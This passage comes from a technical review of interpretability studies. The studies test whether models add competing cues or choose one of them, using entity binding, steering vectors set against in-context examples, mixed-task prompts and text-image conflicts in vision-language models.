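| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional term confined to one group | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
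| No positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| No lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| No reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Gaussian positional term only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| All probability on group P | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The lexical term matters most when the answer comes last and the reflexive term when it comes first, as in the position experiment.

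Gur-Arieh and colleagues compare the full formula's average of 0.95 with 0.44 for position alone, which is below the 0.50 for a uniform guess. The version that averages 0.44 puts all its probability on a single group, so it does badly whenever the model picks a neighbouring one. The Gaussian positional term alone averages 0.76, so much of the gap between 0.44 and 0.95 comes from allowing the positional signal to be imprecise, before adding any other mechanism.

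The ablations may also exaggerate each term's importance. A formula with only the lexical term scored 0.12 when the answer came first. Setting all its weights to zero would have matched the uniform guess's 0.44, so 0.12 can't be its best fit. If the other reduced formulas also fell short of their best fit, the full formula's advantage over them is smaller than it looks.

A prediction with a similarity of 0.95 can also have a sizeable error. With two possible answers, predicting 50% for an answer whose true probability is 75% would score 0.95 but be off by 1.1 logits.

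### Filler text and other models

To make the lists more like ordinary text, Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences that mention no entities, such as "this is a known fact", between the groups. The results hardly changed even when this filler made the text ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism determined fewer answers, while the positional mechanism and the unmatched answers near its answer accounted for slightly more. By 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group.

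The positional mechanism determined slightly more of the answers while its signal became less precise. Its share of the answers, like any win rate, is therefore a poor measure of its weight.

The balance between the mechanisms also depends on how a model is built and trained. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) applied the same kind of intervention to text lists of up to eight objects. It found that models trained only on text relied mainly on position, while versions also trained on images relied mainly on matching content.

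Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, repeated the 20-group experiment on 22 models and looked at how each model represents word order. Rotary position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. Thirteen of the models apply it the same way in every layer, while the other nine vary it between layers or leave it out of some. The ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive answers combined was at least 0.59 in each of the thirteen models and at most 0.53 in each of the nine.

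That clean separation depends on leaving out the answers that match no mechanism. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that such answers cluster around the positional signal. Counting them as positional raises the ratio for SmolLM3 3B, one of the nine models with varied encoding, from 0.49 to 1.56. That is higher than the 1.25 for Gemma 2 9B, which uses one encoding throughout.

Small models that differ only in their design provide better evidence. Restricting the encoding to layers that see only the most recent 128 tokens lowered the ratio from 0.30 to 0.14. Counting the unmatched answers as positional gives 0.72 and 0.43, so the ratio still falls.

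Enouen and Galhotra also gave these small models a task with graded competition between lexical cues. A long text contained four numbers, each labelled with a four-word key, and the model had to give the number for one key. The more words the keys shared, the harder they were to tell apart. The last row is calculated from the published percentages.

| Words shared by all four keys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
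|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, encoding in every layer | 97.0% | 90.8% | 84.6% | 70.8% |
| Correct, encoding in local layers only | 88.2% | 73.0% | 57.4% | 52.6% |
| Gap in log-odds | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.8 |

They concluded that similar keys amplify the difference between the two designs, because the gap grows from 8.8 percentage points when the keys share no words to 27.2 when they share two. In log-odds, the gap stays about the same and then shrinks, so although the second design is worse throughout, similar keys don't increase its disadvantage on this scale.

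### Adding signals or selecting one

The good fit of an additive formula is not conclusive evidence for additive voting, because the formula was fitted to averaged probabilities. As with random routing, a model that used a different mechanism on each prompt could produce the same averages. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) considered this possibility in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, where they trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers. In the middle layers, no single account of which numbers the network had already added was fully accurate, so they proposed a combined account in which different inputs activate different intermediate steps. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite this method as their basis, although their own formula uses all three mechanisms on every input.

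They did not fit an alternative formula that selects one mechanism per prompt, though it would make different predictions from a formula that adds the signals when two signals point to the same group. Suppose that when the positional and lexical signals disagree, the group each one points to receives 40% of the probability on average, and the other 18 groups receive about 1% each.

If the signals add, each adds 3.6 logits to its group. When they agree, their shared group gets 7.2 logits, which gives it a probability of 98.6%. If instead one signal decides each prompt, that signal must give its group a probability of 79% to produce the same averages, and the shared group also gets 79% when the signals agree. This holds whether the model picks the signal at random or picks the stronger one (winner-take-all arbitration).

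In a test of this kind, Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with the reflexive one when the answer came first, and with the lexical one when it came last. In both cases, Gemma 2 2B consistently gave the answer on which the two signals agreed. But Enouen and Galhotra found that when all three signals disagreed, 31% of the same model's answers, pooled over 29 tasks, matched neither the answer indicated by any of the mechanisms nor the original answer. If a single mechanism decided each prompt, it would have failed to produce its own answer in those cases, and it should fail about as often when another mechanism agrees with it.

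Ordinary prompts, where all three signals agree, support the same conclusion. *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of conference slides by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, reports that accuracy stays above 98% as lists grow longer, even though the model relies less on position. Adding the signals together explains this. If a blurred positional signal gives 2.0 logits to the right group and 2.1 to its neighbour, the model picks the neighbour, but a lexical signal that adds 1 logit to the right group reverses the result.

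The agreement test is therefore evidence against the idea that one mechanism is selected for each prompt, at least in this model. It doesn't show that a losing answer's signals still affect the output, because the hybrid rule, which adds up the signals for each answer and then keeps only the answer with the highest total, would also pass the test.

Another experiment removed the lexical or reflexive signal from the competition by pointing it to an entity missing from the list. The model then relied on the positional signal, with the usual errors around the position it indicated. Additive voting predicts this, but so does winner-take-all arbitration, because the positional signal is the strongest one left.

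#### Where the formula fails

Strict additivity also has a problem, because the signals affect each other. In the average logits, Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the lexical contribution grow and the positional one shrink when those two signals pointed to nearby groups. The lexical contribution shrank when the lexical and reflexive signals pointed to nearby groups. At larger distances, the positional and lexical signals did not affect each other.

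The formula can explain part of the first result, because the bell curve also raises the scores of groups near P, so a lexical peak there should be higher. But the formula can't reduce the positional or lexical contribution based on where another signal points. Competition within a single attention head doesn't readily explain the pattern either, because it should also make distant signals weaken each other.

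These comparisons moved the lexical signal along the list, which also changes the lexical weight, since that weight depends on position. Keeping the lexical signal in place and moving the positional one would be cleaner. Gur-Arieh and colleagues plotted average logits for this case too, but did not report an interaction contrast, which could be calculated from the existing 8,000 combinations. Given that total, two or more signals coincide in 1,160 of the combinations. Adding and selecting differ most in these, so the formula's error on them alone would be informative.

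The logits from single interventions could show whether a losing signal still has an effect. Suppose the positional signal points to group 6, the lexical signal points to group 14, and the model answers with the entity in group 14. Under additive voting, the logit for group 6's entity should still exceed the logit for an entity in a distant group, such as group 2, by the usual amount, but under winner-take-all arbitration that gap should disappear whenever the lexical signal wins. The paper reports only averages of these logits, which could hide such differences between prompts.

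The attention-blocking experiment also suggests a way to vary the strength of one signal. In the run that supplies the saved state, an experimenter could multiply the connection that carries the reflexive pointer by factors between 0 and 1 instead of blocking it. This would weaken the reflexive signal in steps while leaving the lexical signal largely intact. If the signals add, a given step should lower the reflexive group's score, relative to a distant group's, by the same amount wherever the positional signal points.

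## In-context examples against steering or against other examples

The list experiments used each signal at the strength it already had in the saved state. With a steering vector, the experimenter can set the strength directly by choosing the number that multiplies the vector. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) sets steering against worked examples in the prompt, which are easy to count. Models can pick up patterns from such examples without further training, which is called in-context learning.

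In one task, a model labels sentences from financial texts as Positive, Neutral or Negative. The examples in the prompt rotate the labels, so that each label stands for a different sentiment than usual, and the model has to apply the new scheme to one more sentence. In other tasks, which use personas, the prompt asks "Is the following statement something you would say?" and the model answers yes or no. In one set of 1,000 questions, the examples all give the answers of someone who believes life has no meaning.

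To make a steering vector for a persona, Bigelow and colleagues ran the model on questions followed by the persona's answer, and on questions followed by the opposite answer. They averaged each group's last-token activations at one layer and subtracted the second average from the first. The persona answers "yes" to half of the questions and "no" to the rest, so a mere preference for "yes" should cancel out. For the sentiment task, they subtracted activations for the ordinary labels from those for the rotated labels.

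They then added m times this vector to the model's activations at that layer. A positive m pushes the model towards the persona, as the examples do, while a negative m pushes it away, so the vector and the examples conflict.

### Adding evidence to a prior

Let D be the log-odds of the persona's answer, N the number of examples, and b the starting log-odds, which are negative if the model is unlikely to adopt the persona without examples. Under Bayes' rule, the examples add the log of their likelihood ratio to b. This ratio is the probability of the examples if the persona applies, divided by their probability if it doesn't.

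Steering changes the starting point. If the log-odds are a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, adding m times a vector to the activations adds m times some fixed number a to the log-odds, whatever the prompt contains.

The examples supply the evidence. If each one counted equally, ten examples would count ten times as much as one. But earlier studies had found that a model's error in predicting the n-th example falls roughly as 1/n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. Following *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally (2025)*, Bigelow and colleagues count each example in proportion to this remaining error, so an answer that the model already expects adds little. The sum of 1/n^α over N examples is roughly N^(1−α)/(1−α). Absorbing the constants into γ gives

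D = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, the evidence grows as the square root of N, so doubling it takes four times as many examples. This discount describes how models behave and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. An ideal observer choosing between two fixed hypotheses would give the hundredth independent example as much weight as the first. The evidence in the formula has no upper limit, unlike the effect of repeating the same statement.

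The formula is additive voting, with the strength of the examples measured as N^(1−α) instead of N.

### The crossover point

Setting D to 0 gives the crossover point as a number of examples, N*:

N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the exponent is 2 and N* is (4 − m)². The table gives D, with the probability of the persona's answer in brackets.

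| Steering | 4 examples | 9 examples | 16 examples | 25 examples | 36 examples | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = −1 | −3 (5%) | −2 (12%) | −1 (27%) | 0 (50%) | +1 (73%) | 25 |
| m = 0 | −2 (12%) | −1 (27%) | 0 (50%) | +1 (73%) | +2 (88%) | 16 |
| m = +1 | −1 (27%) | 0 (50%) | +1 (73%) | +2 (88%) | +3 (95%) | 9 |

One unit of steering always has an effect of 1 logit, but cancelling a negative unit takes 9 more examples, while a positive unit reduces the number needed by only 7. Unequal shifts in the number of examples are therefore not evidence that steering and the examples interact.

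Winner-take-all arbitration instead predicts that the crossover would stay at 16 examples in all three rows. Sixteen examples contribute 4 logits and the vector contributes at most 1 in either direction, so the vector would have no effect.

Behaviour can still change suddenly when the effects of cues add. If a, b and γ were all three times as large, the crossover points would be the same, but with 16 examples, moving m from −1 to +1 would raise the probability of the persona's answer from 5% to 95%, with D passing through every value in between. Plotting the number of examples on a logarithmic axis makes the change look even sharper, because each doubling of N adds more evidence than the previous one.

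### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four numbers to a grid of 29 steering strengths and 25 example counts, from 0 to 128. For each cell, they averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 randomly sampled sequences of examples. They left out about three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the behaviour at those strengths from the rest of the grid. The table gives the correlations between these predictions and the models' actual behaviour.

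| Model and task | Probabilities | Crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five persona sets | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, persona sets | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, persona sets | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, persona sets | 0.98 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rotated sentiment labels | 0.96 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, traits the model already leans towards | 0.87 | not reported |

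Positive steering shifted the learning curve towards fewer examples, and negative steering shifted it towards more. This is evidence against winner-take-all arbitration, particularly under negative steering, where the examples have to outweigh both the vector and the model's existing bias against the persona's answer to reach the crossover. The examples must therefore be the stronger cue there, yet the vector still moves the crossover. Random routing doesn't fit well either. If the vector decided a fixed share of the prompts, negative steering would cap the probability of the persona's answer, but with many examples that probability came close to 100% at every steering strength in the fitted range.

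The correlations are weaker evidence that the effects add exactly. Suppose that steering also changed the weight of the in-context examples, so that γ was 1 + 0.1·m in the earlier example. The crossover points for m = −1, 0 and +1 would be about 31, 16 and 7 instead of 25, 16 and 9. The two sets have a correlation of 0.997, although only the first includes an interaction. Bigelow and colleagues did not fit a formula with an interaction term. Adding the term c·m·N^(1−α) and reporting how narrowly the data constrain c would test additivity directly.

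### How much of the addition is built in?

If everything after the steered layer were linear, adding a vector would shift D by the same amount whatever the examples were, and additivity would follow from arithmetic. Bigelow and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12 of 32, so the vector passes through some 20 non-linear layers and additivity isn't guaranteed. The result shows that those layers respond almost linearly to changes of this size, but it doesn't show that the model weighs two pieces of evidence.

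The linear response held only for m between −1.5 and 1.5 on the two persona sets about nihilism, and between −3 and 3 on the other three. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards 50%, even when the prompt contained many examples. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength (2026)* also notes that overly strong steering can degrade performance. Bigelow and colleagues chose the range for their main analysis partly because the response was well behaved there. In phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. They suggest that the model may represent these concepts non-linearly or not at all, or that their method of making the vector failed to capture them.

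In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of steering directly on the logit scale. They gave Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of words produced by random walks on one of two graphs, a grid or a ring of 16 words, so each word is a neighbour of the previous one. They then made a grid-minus-ring vector and added it at the last token of ring sequences. They measured the effect as the change in the model's preference, in logits, for grid neighbours over ring neighbours, divided by the difference in that preference between real grid and ring sequences.

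| Multiplier | −5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | −0.192 | 0.042 | 0.087 | 0.180 | 0.449 |
| Effect per unit | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.087 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The response was almost perfectly proportional when the vector opposed the sequence, but each unit had less than half that effect when the vector pushed further towards the ring. A single weight for steering would not capture this difference.

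#### When the model sees new evidence

Bigelow and colleagues applied the vector while the model read the examples, so it could also have changed how the model processed them. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses. They made a vector from the difference between records with 75% and 25% heads, applied it, and then showed the model new tosses.

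With the vector in place at every position, its effect on the log-odds stayed constant in Llama-3.1-8B as the number of new tosses grew, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. In Qwen3.8-27B, the effect grew with the number of tosses. In Qwen3-8B, the vector had no effect on the prediction before any new tosses, but shifted it by 1.0 to 2.3 logits once there were some. The model also became less responsive to those tosses. The slope of its predicted probability of heads against the proportion of heads in 16 new tosses fell from 0.67 to 0.10. Part of this fall comes from measuring the slope in probability rather than log-odds. But if the predictions had been centred on 50%, a shift of 2.3 logits alone would have lowered the slope only to about 0.24, so the vector seems to have also reduced the tosses' effect on the log-odds.

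The results changed again when Li, Wu and colleagues added the vector only once, at the end of the original record. An ideal observer would give that record less weight as new tosses arrived, so they compared the vector's effect with the effect of a real difference between records. After 16 new tosses, the two models with 8 billion parameters retained at most 12% and 24% of the vector's effect, compared with 42% and 43% of the real difference's effect. A neutral passage of the same length left the vector's effect in place, so the new evidence must have reduced it. Qwen3.8-27B retained 34 to 61% of the vector's effect and 29% of the real difference's effect. The weight of a steering vector therefore depends on whether the experimenter keeps adding it.

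### What the averages leave undecided

Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than it fits the raw data. Single prompts may behave differently from the average, as with the hard switches that produced a smooth curve.

Averaging across prompts also makes the weights look smaller. Suppose a and γ are both 1 on every prompt, but b is −6 on half of them and −2 on the rest. With 16 examples, the average probability of the persona's answer is 50%, so the crossover is the same as if b were −4 throughout. Raising m from 0 to 1 adds 1 logit on each prompt, but the average probability rises only to 61%, a shift of 0.45 logits. Increasing the number of examples from 16 to 25 gives the same underestimate. Averaging distorts the crossover point less than it distorts either weight, because the crossover depends on ratios such as a/γ.

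To test whether the effects add on single prompts, the experimenter could measure D for each of the 100 sequences with and without the vector. If the formula holds, the vector should shift D by about the same amount in every sequence.

### Examples of two tasks in one prompt

In an earlier study, *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) set examples against other examples by giving models prompts that mixed several tasks. In one set of prompts, some examples paired a country with its capital, others with its continent, and the rest with its own name in uppercase. The last line gave only a country, so each task implied a different answer.

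With 20 examples of each task in random order, GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B typically gave appreciable probability to the answers of at least two tasks. The split was uneven; GPT-3.5, for instance, strongly favored capitals. When a prompt mixed sums written as digits and as words in three languages, Llama-3 70B gave the four correct answers probabilities of 52, 22, 13 and 11%. A model that selected one task per prompt would have given almost all the probability to a single answer.

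Xiong and colleagues also varied the proportions. They trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each contained only one task, such as picking out the second or the sixth character of a string, and then tested it on prompts that mixed examples of those two tasks. The probability of each answer roughly followed its task's share of the examples. A second model, trained to add a fixed number, behaved the same way. The output probabilities also matched the proportions more closely in larger Qwen models than in smaller ones.

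The square-root rule predicts a different result from following the proportions. The table assumes 40 examples in total, no bias, and a weight of 1 for the square root of each count.

| Examples of tasks A and B | 20 and 20 | 30 and 10 | 36 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A, following the proportions | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Additive voting with square roots | 50% | 91% | 98% |
| Winner-take-all with square roots | tie | 99.6% | 99.8% |

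A model that follows the proportions can be additive in log-odds. If A has 30 examples and B has 10, the odds are 30/10 and D is log 30 − log 10. Doubling A's examples adds 0.69 logits however many examples B has, so the strength of each cue is the logarithm of its count. But Xiong and colleagues varied the proportions, which raises one count while lowering the other. Testing for an interaction would require varying the counts separately, for example by combining 5 or 10 examples of A with 5 or 10 of B.

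They describe the output as a weighted sum of each task's probabilities. Random routing gives the same formula, but here the mixture appears in the output for a single prompt. With two tasks and one clear answer each, any split between the answers can be written either as mixed probabilities or as added log-odds. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the model doesn't select just one task, but it can't show which rule the model uses to blend them.

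Xiong and colleagues found that after a model generates the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with a single task. The sampled token becomes a new cue in the prompt, which makes the task it came from more likely.

#### Blending the tasks inside the model

Xiong and colleagues then tried to reproduce the effect without mixed examples. They ran Llama-3 8B on prompts with 60 examples of one task and averaged the activations at the last token to get a task vector. Inserting this vector into a prompt without examples makes the model perform the task. They blended the vectors for two tasks in different proportions and compared the model's output with its output on mixed prompts.

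The blends gave probability to both tasks' answers, but they gave more to irrelevant answers than mixed prompts did, and their curves were less straight. Xiong and colleagues concluded that blending vectors doesn't fully explain the behaviour. The bent curves alone don't count against addition. If the pure vectors gave D values of +6 and −6 and the later layers were linear, a blend with 75% of the first vector would give D = +3, or 95% for its answer, whereas a 75% share would require D = 1.1. The irrelevant answers are stronger evidence that a blended vector differs from what a mixed prompt produces.

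In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced the contribution of each example. They identified attention heads that carry information about the task and summed the heads' outputs at the last token into one vector. They then computed this vector again for each example, letting the last token attend only to that example and the question. In Gemma-2-2B, a weighted sum of these single-example vectors explained on average at least 87.5% of the variation in the full vector. Inserting the weighted sum into a prompt without examples preserved most of the full vector's effect.

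A weighted sum is partly expected, because attention heads combine positions that way. The weights are more informative, and they depended on the other examples, so adding an example can change how much the others count. Wang and colleagues made prompts in which two-thirds of the examples fitted more than one task and the rest fitted only one. The heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, and this difference grew when examples could draw on information from earlier ones.

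#### Competition or dilution?

Kowalyshyn and colleagues fitted an extended version of Bigelow and colleagues' formula to sequences that mixed 100-token segments from the grid and the ring. When the shares were equal, both graphs were visible in the model's activations, in separate directions. As the ring's share grew, the model needed a longer sequence before it reliably predicted grid neighbours. Kowalyshyn and colleagues interpret this delay as competition between the graphs.

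But a larger share for the ring also means fewer grid segments in a sequence of the same length. If the grid's share falls from 100% to 50%, the sequence must be twice as long to contain the same number of grid steps, even if the ring has no effect. The paper's formula gives each graph a curve that depends only on the evidence for that graph. To measure competition, an experimenter could keep the number of grid segments fixed and add either ring segments or unrelated text of the same length. If the ring segments lowered the preference for grid neighbours more than the unrelated text did, the difference would be the ring's own contribution.

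## Text against image

When a prompt mixes examples of two tasks, adding evidence for one task makes the prompt longer or leaves less room for the other. Conflicts between text and images are easier to control, because an experimenter can blur the image or garble the text given to a vision-language model while hardly changing the length of the prompt.

Zhang and colleagues graded the difficulty of both cues in a colour-naming task. The image might show a red square while the text implies that the square is blue. They made the image harder to read over 14 levels by shrinking the square and surrounding it with up to 70 other shapes, some of which overlapped it. The text had three levels of difficulty. The easiest states that the square is blue, the next says that the square is the same colour as a pentagon and that the pentagon is blue, and the hardest compares the square to the wings of a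 morpho butterfly.

A level that looks hard to a person may be easy for a model, so Zhang and colleagues measured each model's uncertainty with only the image or only the text. Their measure was entropy, calculated from the probability p of every token that could come next as the answer:

H = −(sum of p·log p over all tokens)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain, about 0.10 when it splits its probability 98 to 2 between two answers, and 0.69 when it splits it evenly. For the model LLaVA-1.6-7B, the average entropy rose from about 0.25 on the easiest images to over 1.5 on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues then compared the two cues:

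relative uncertainty = 2·(H for text − H for image) / (H for text + H for image)

Relative uncertainty runs from −2, when the model is certain given only the text, to +2, when it is certain given only the image. All six models tested became steadily less likely to follow the text as relative uncertainty rose.

### The balance point

The balance point is the relative uncertainty, measured in entropy, at which a model follows the text half the time. If it is below zero, the text has to be clearer than the image for the model to follow it half the time, so the model leans towards the image. The Qwen models had balance points below zero, while those of the LLaVA models were near or above zero.

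An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking based on win rates, as it did for Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL. Suppose an older model has a balance point of −0.2 and a newer one has −0.6, and that each unit of relative uncertainty changes the log-odds by 3. The older model reads these images well, so its typical prompt has a relative uncertainty of +0.5, and it follows the text 11% of the time. The newer model's typical prompt has a relative uncertainty of −0.5, and it follows the text 43% of the time, so it seems more text-bound. But when both cues are equally clear, the older model follows the text 35% of the time and the newer model only 14%.

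Zhang and colleagues call the balance point an inherent preference, but their own curves show that it varies considerably between datasets, so it depends on the material as well as the model. Like any crossover point, it also can't distinguish a general bias towards one source from a difference in weights.

Relative uncertainty depends only on the ratio of the two entropies. Entropies of 0.1 and 0.3 therefore give the same value as 0.5 and 1.5, although both cues are much weaker in the second case. To check whether total entropy matters, Zhang and colleagues split the prompts into low and high total entropy. The curves had the same shape in both groups, but the balance points were slightly closer to zero when total entropy was high. *Beyond Fixed Biases*, a 2026 conference paper on the same framework, reports that the trend also holds for other measures of uncertainty.

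### Switching between layers

Zhang and colleagues also converted the activations after each layer into vocabulary scores to see which answer was ahead. On prompts within 0.5 of the balance point, the lead in LLaVA-1.6-7B switched between the text's colour and the image's colour 1.43 times on average. On clearer prompts it switched 0.71 times. In a control where the text gave the colour of a different shape, the lead in LLaVA-1.5-7B switched 0.35 times.

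They interpret the switching as hesitation, and as the reason models divide their answers near the balance point. Additive voting would also produce switching. Suppose successive layers add +1.0, −1.2, +0.5 and −0.4 to D, with the text's answer as A. The running totals are +1.0, −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1, so the lead changes three times. If the text had started 3 logits ahead, the same layers would never change the lead. Frequent switching shows that the two answers are close, whatever rule combines the cues.

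### A sharp switch in the win rate

The falling curve can't separate the two rules either, because it counts answers. In Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, there is a more dramatic example from a Qwen3 model, which at first sight looks like winner-take-all arbitration:

| | Original image | Blur 1 | Blur 2 | Blur 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct with the image alone | 85% | 84% | 77% | 65% |
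| Gives the image's answer in a conflict | 47% | 40% | 14% | 3% |
| Gives the text's answer in a conflict | 42% | 49% | 74% | 85% |

The model could still read most of the blurred images, but it almost stopped following them when they conflicted with the text. This could be because an image shown alone only has to outweigh the model's other guesses, whereas in a conflict it has to outweigh a strong text. Suppose the text contributes 3 logits on average, blur lowers the image's average contribution from 3 to 1, and each contribution varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With no offset and greedy decoding, the image alone would still give the right answer 84% of the time, down from 99.9%. In a conflict, its win rate would fall from 50% to 8% under either rule.

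### Testing the two rules on single prompts

Barua and colleagues tested the rules more directly by predicting D itself. They collected 2,765 questions about scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes from the benchmarks DocVQA, VQAv2 and RealworldQA. Each question came with an image that supported one answer and a short passage that supported another. For example, one question asks for the colour of the sky, and comes with a photograph of a blue sky and a passage that describes the sky as overcast and grey.

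They resized all the images to about the same number of pixels, then blurred each one at six levels, from no blur to a radius of 32 pixels. They also replaced the passage's words with random words from other passages, at six levels from 0 to 100%. A word replaced at one level stayed replaced at all higher levels. Combining the two gave a grid of 36 cells for every question.

For each cell they measured the model's preference for the text's answer over the image's answer in four contexts:

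- D0, with the question alone (they call this the prior)
- D_text, with the question and the passage
- D_image, with the question and the image
- D, with all three

Their additive rule gives each cue's contribution its own weight:

D = D0 + w_text·(D_text − D0) + w_image·(D_image − D0)

If both weights are 1, this is the additive prediction from the single-cue baselines, with nothing to fit.

The rival rule, from Barua and colleagues, uses whichever of D_text and D_image is further from zero. It is close to winner-take-all arbitration, but it compares total preferences instead of contributions. In the earlier example with D0 = +0.5, D_text = +2.5 and D_image = −2.5, the image contributes more, so winner-take-all arbitration predicts −2.5. The rival rule predicts +2.5, because D_text and D_image are equally far from zero and the rule favours the text in a tie. The difference should matter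 most for Gemma3-4B, where the standard deviation of D0 across questions was 3.7 to 6.1, compared with 0.7 to 1.1 for Qwen3.5-4B.

#### Fitting on the edge, testing in the interior

Barua and colleagues fitted the additive rule's weights separately for each model and dataset, using only the 11 cells on the edge of the grid, where the image or the passage (or both) is intact. They then used the rule to predict D for new questions in the 25 interior cells, where blur and word replacement occur together.

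The table shows R², the share of the variation in D that each rule explains, averaged over the three datasets. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average D. The last three models are larger versions that Barua and colleagues added as a check.

| Model | More confident cue | Unweighted addition | Fitted addition | Fitted, with interaction | Fitted, with free prior and constant |
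|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.852 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.452 | 0.477 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.817 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.472 | 0.504 | 0.692 | 0.690 | 0.690 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.592 | 0.625 | 0.860 | 0.860 | 0.866 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.591 | 0.732 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.506 | 0.820 | 0.819 | 0.821 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.506 | 0.568 | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.761 |

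The fitted additive rule beats the winner-take-all rule, which follows the more confident cue, by 0.22 to 0.55. Barua and colleagues take the gap in the four main models as support for blending over winner-take-all. But only the additive rule has fitted weights, so the fair comparison is between winner-take-all and unweighted addition. Unweighted addition leads by only 0.025 to 0.033 in three of the four main models and by 0.108 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. On RealworldQA, winner-take-all beats unweighted addition in three of the four, though by only 0.003 in GLM-4.6V-Flash.

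Two other results in the paper favour addition more clearly. One measures error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and observed probabilities of the two answers. Unweighted addition has 30 to 43% less of this error than the selection rule in the four main models. Prompts with very large D dominate R², but a miss of several logits on those prompts may hardly change the probabilities.

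The other analysis repeats the test on all 36 cells. Unweighted addition then leads in R² by 0.085 to 0.201, a larger lead than in the main test for all four models. Additive voting predicts this increase because the two rules differ most when both cues are strong, and the main test leaves out the cells with an intact image or passage.

#### What a high score can't rule out

A fitted additive rule can score well even on a model that doesn't add. Suppose that the two contributions vary independently and evenly between zero and the same maximum, with no offset and no noise. The scores follow from the rule that the model really uses:

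| The model's real rule | R² of following the stronger cue | R² of unweighted addition | R² of fitted addition | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive voting | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Winner-take-all | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Random routing, half each | −0.75 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.5 |

An additive fit explains three-quarters of the variation even in a perfect winner-take-all model, so scores of 0.69 to 0.87 are not enough by themselves to establish additive voting. They are evidence against random routing, which would make D unpredictable from one prompt to the next.

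The interaction term does little to distinguish the two rules, because in a balanced design it is zero under both. Its gain of at most 0.001 in the real data is good evidence that the weight on one cue doesn't rise or fall steadily with the strength of the other, but weak evidence against a switch.

The selection rule's low scores exclude a model that follows the more confident cue at its full single-cue strength. A model could still multiply each cue's contribution by its own weight and then follow the larger one. Barua and colleagues did not test a selection rule with fitted weights, or a soft version that leans gradually towards the stronger cue, in the main comparison or the appendices.

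The nearest thing is a random forest, a flexible predictor that averages many decision trees and can approximate switches, gates and weighted versions of both. They gave it the two contributions and D0, and trained it on all 36 cells:

| Model | Fitted addition | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.827 | 0.820 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.794 | 0.809 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.672 | 0.674 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.845 | 0.830 |

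In the noise-free example, a flexible predictor would raise the score for a winner-take-all model from 0.75 to nearly 1. Here it raised the score by at most 0.015 and lowered it in two models, which makes a hidden switch unlikely. The gain from a switch would be smaller if one cue dominated most of the grid, but the text and the image each dominate large parts of it. Fitting the combined model described earlier to Barua and colleagues' measurements would show how sharp a switch is consistent with the data.

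### The fitted weights

Each range below covers the three datasets. The last column is the text's weight divided by the image's.

| Model | Text weight | Image weight | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.83–0.86 | 0.59–0.78 | 1.06–1.45 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.43–0.54 | 0.71–0.82 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.70–0.77 | 0.61–0.75 | 0.96–1.27 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.46–0.60 | 0.77–0.93 | 0.56–0.65 |
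| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.70–0.80 | 0.70–0.82 | 0.97–1.03 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47–0.61 | 0.81–0.90 | 0.58–0.68 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.60–0.74 | 0.71–0.86 | 0.80–0.90 |

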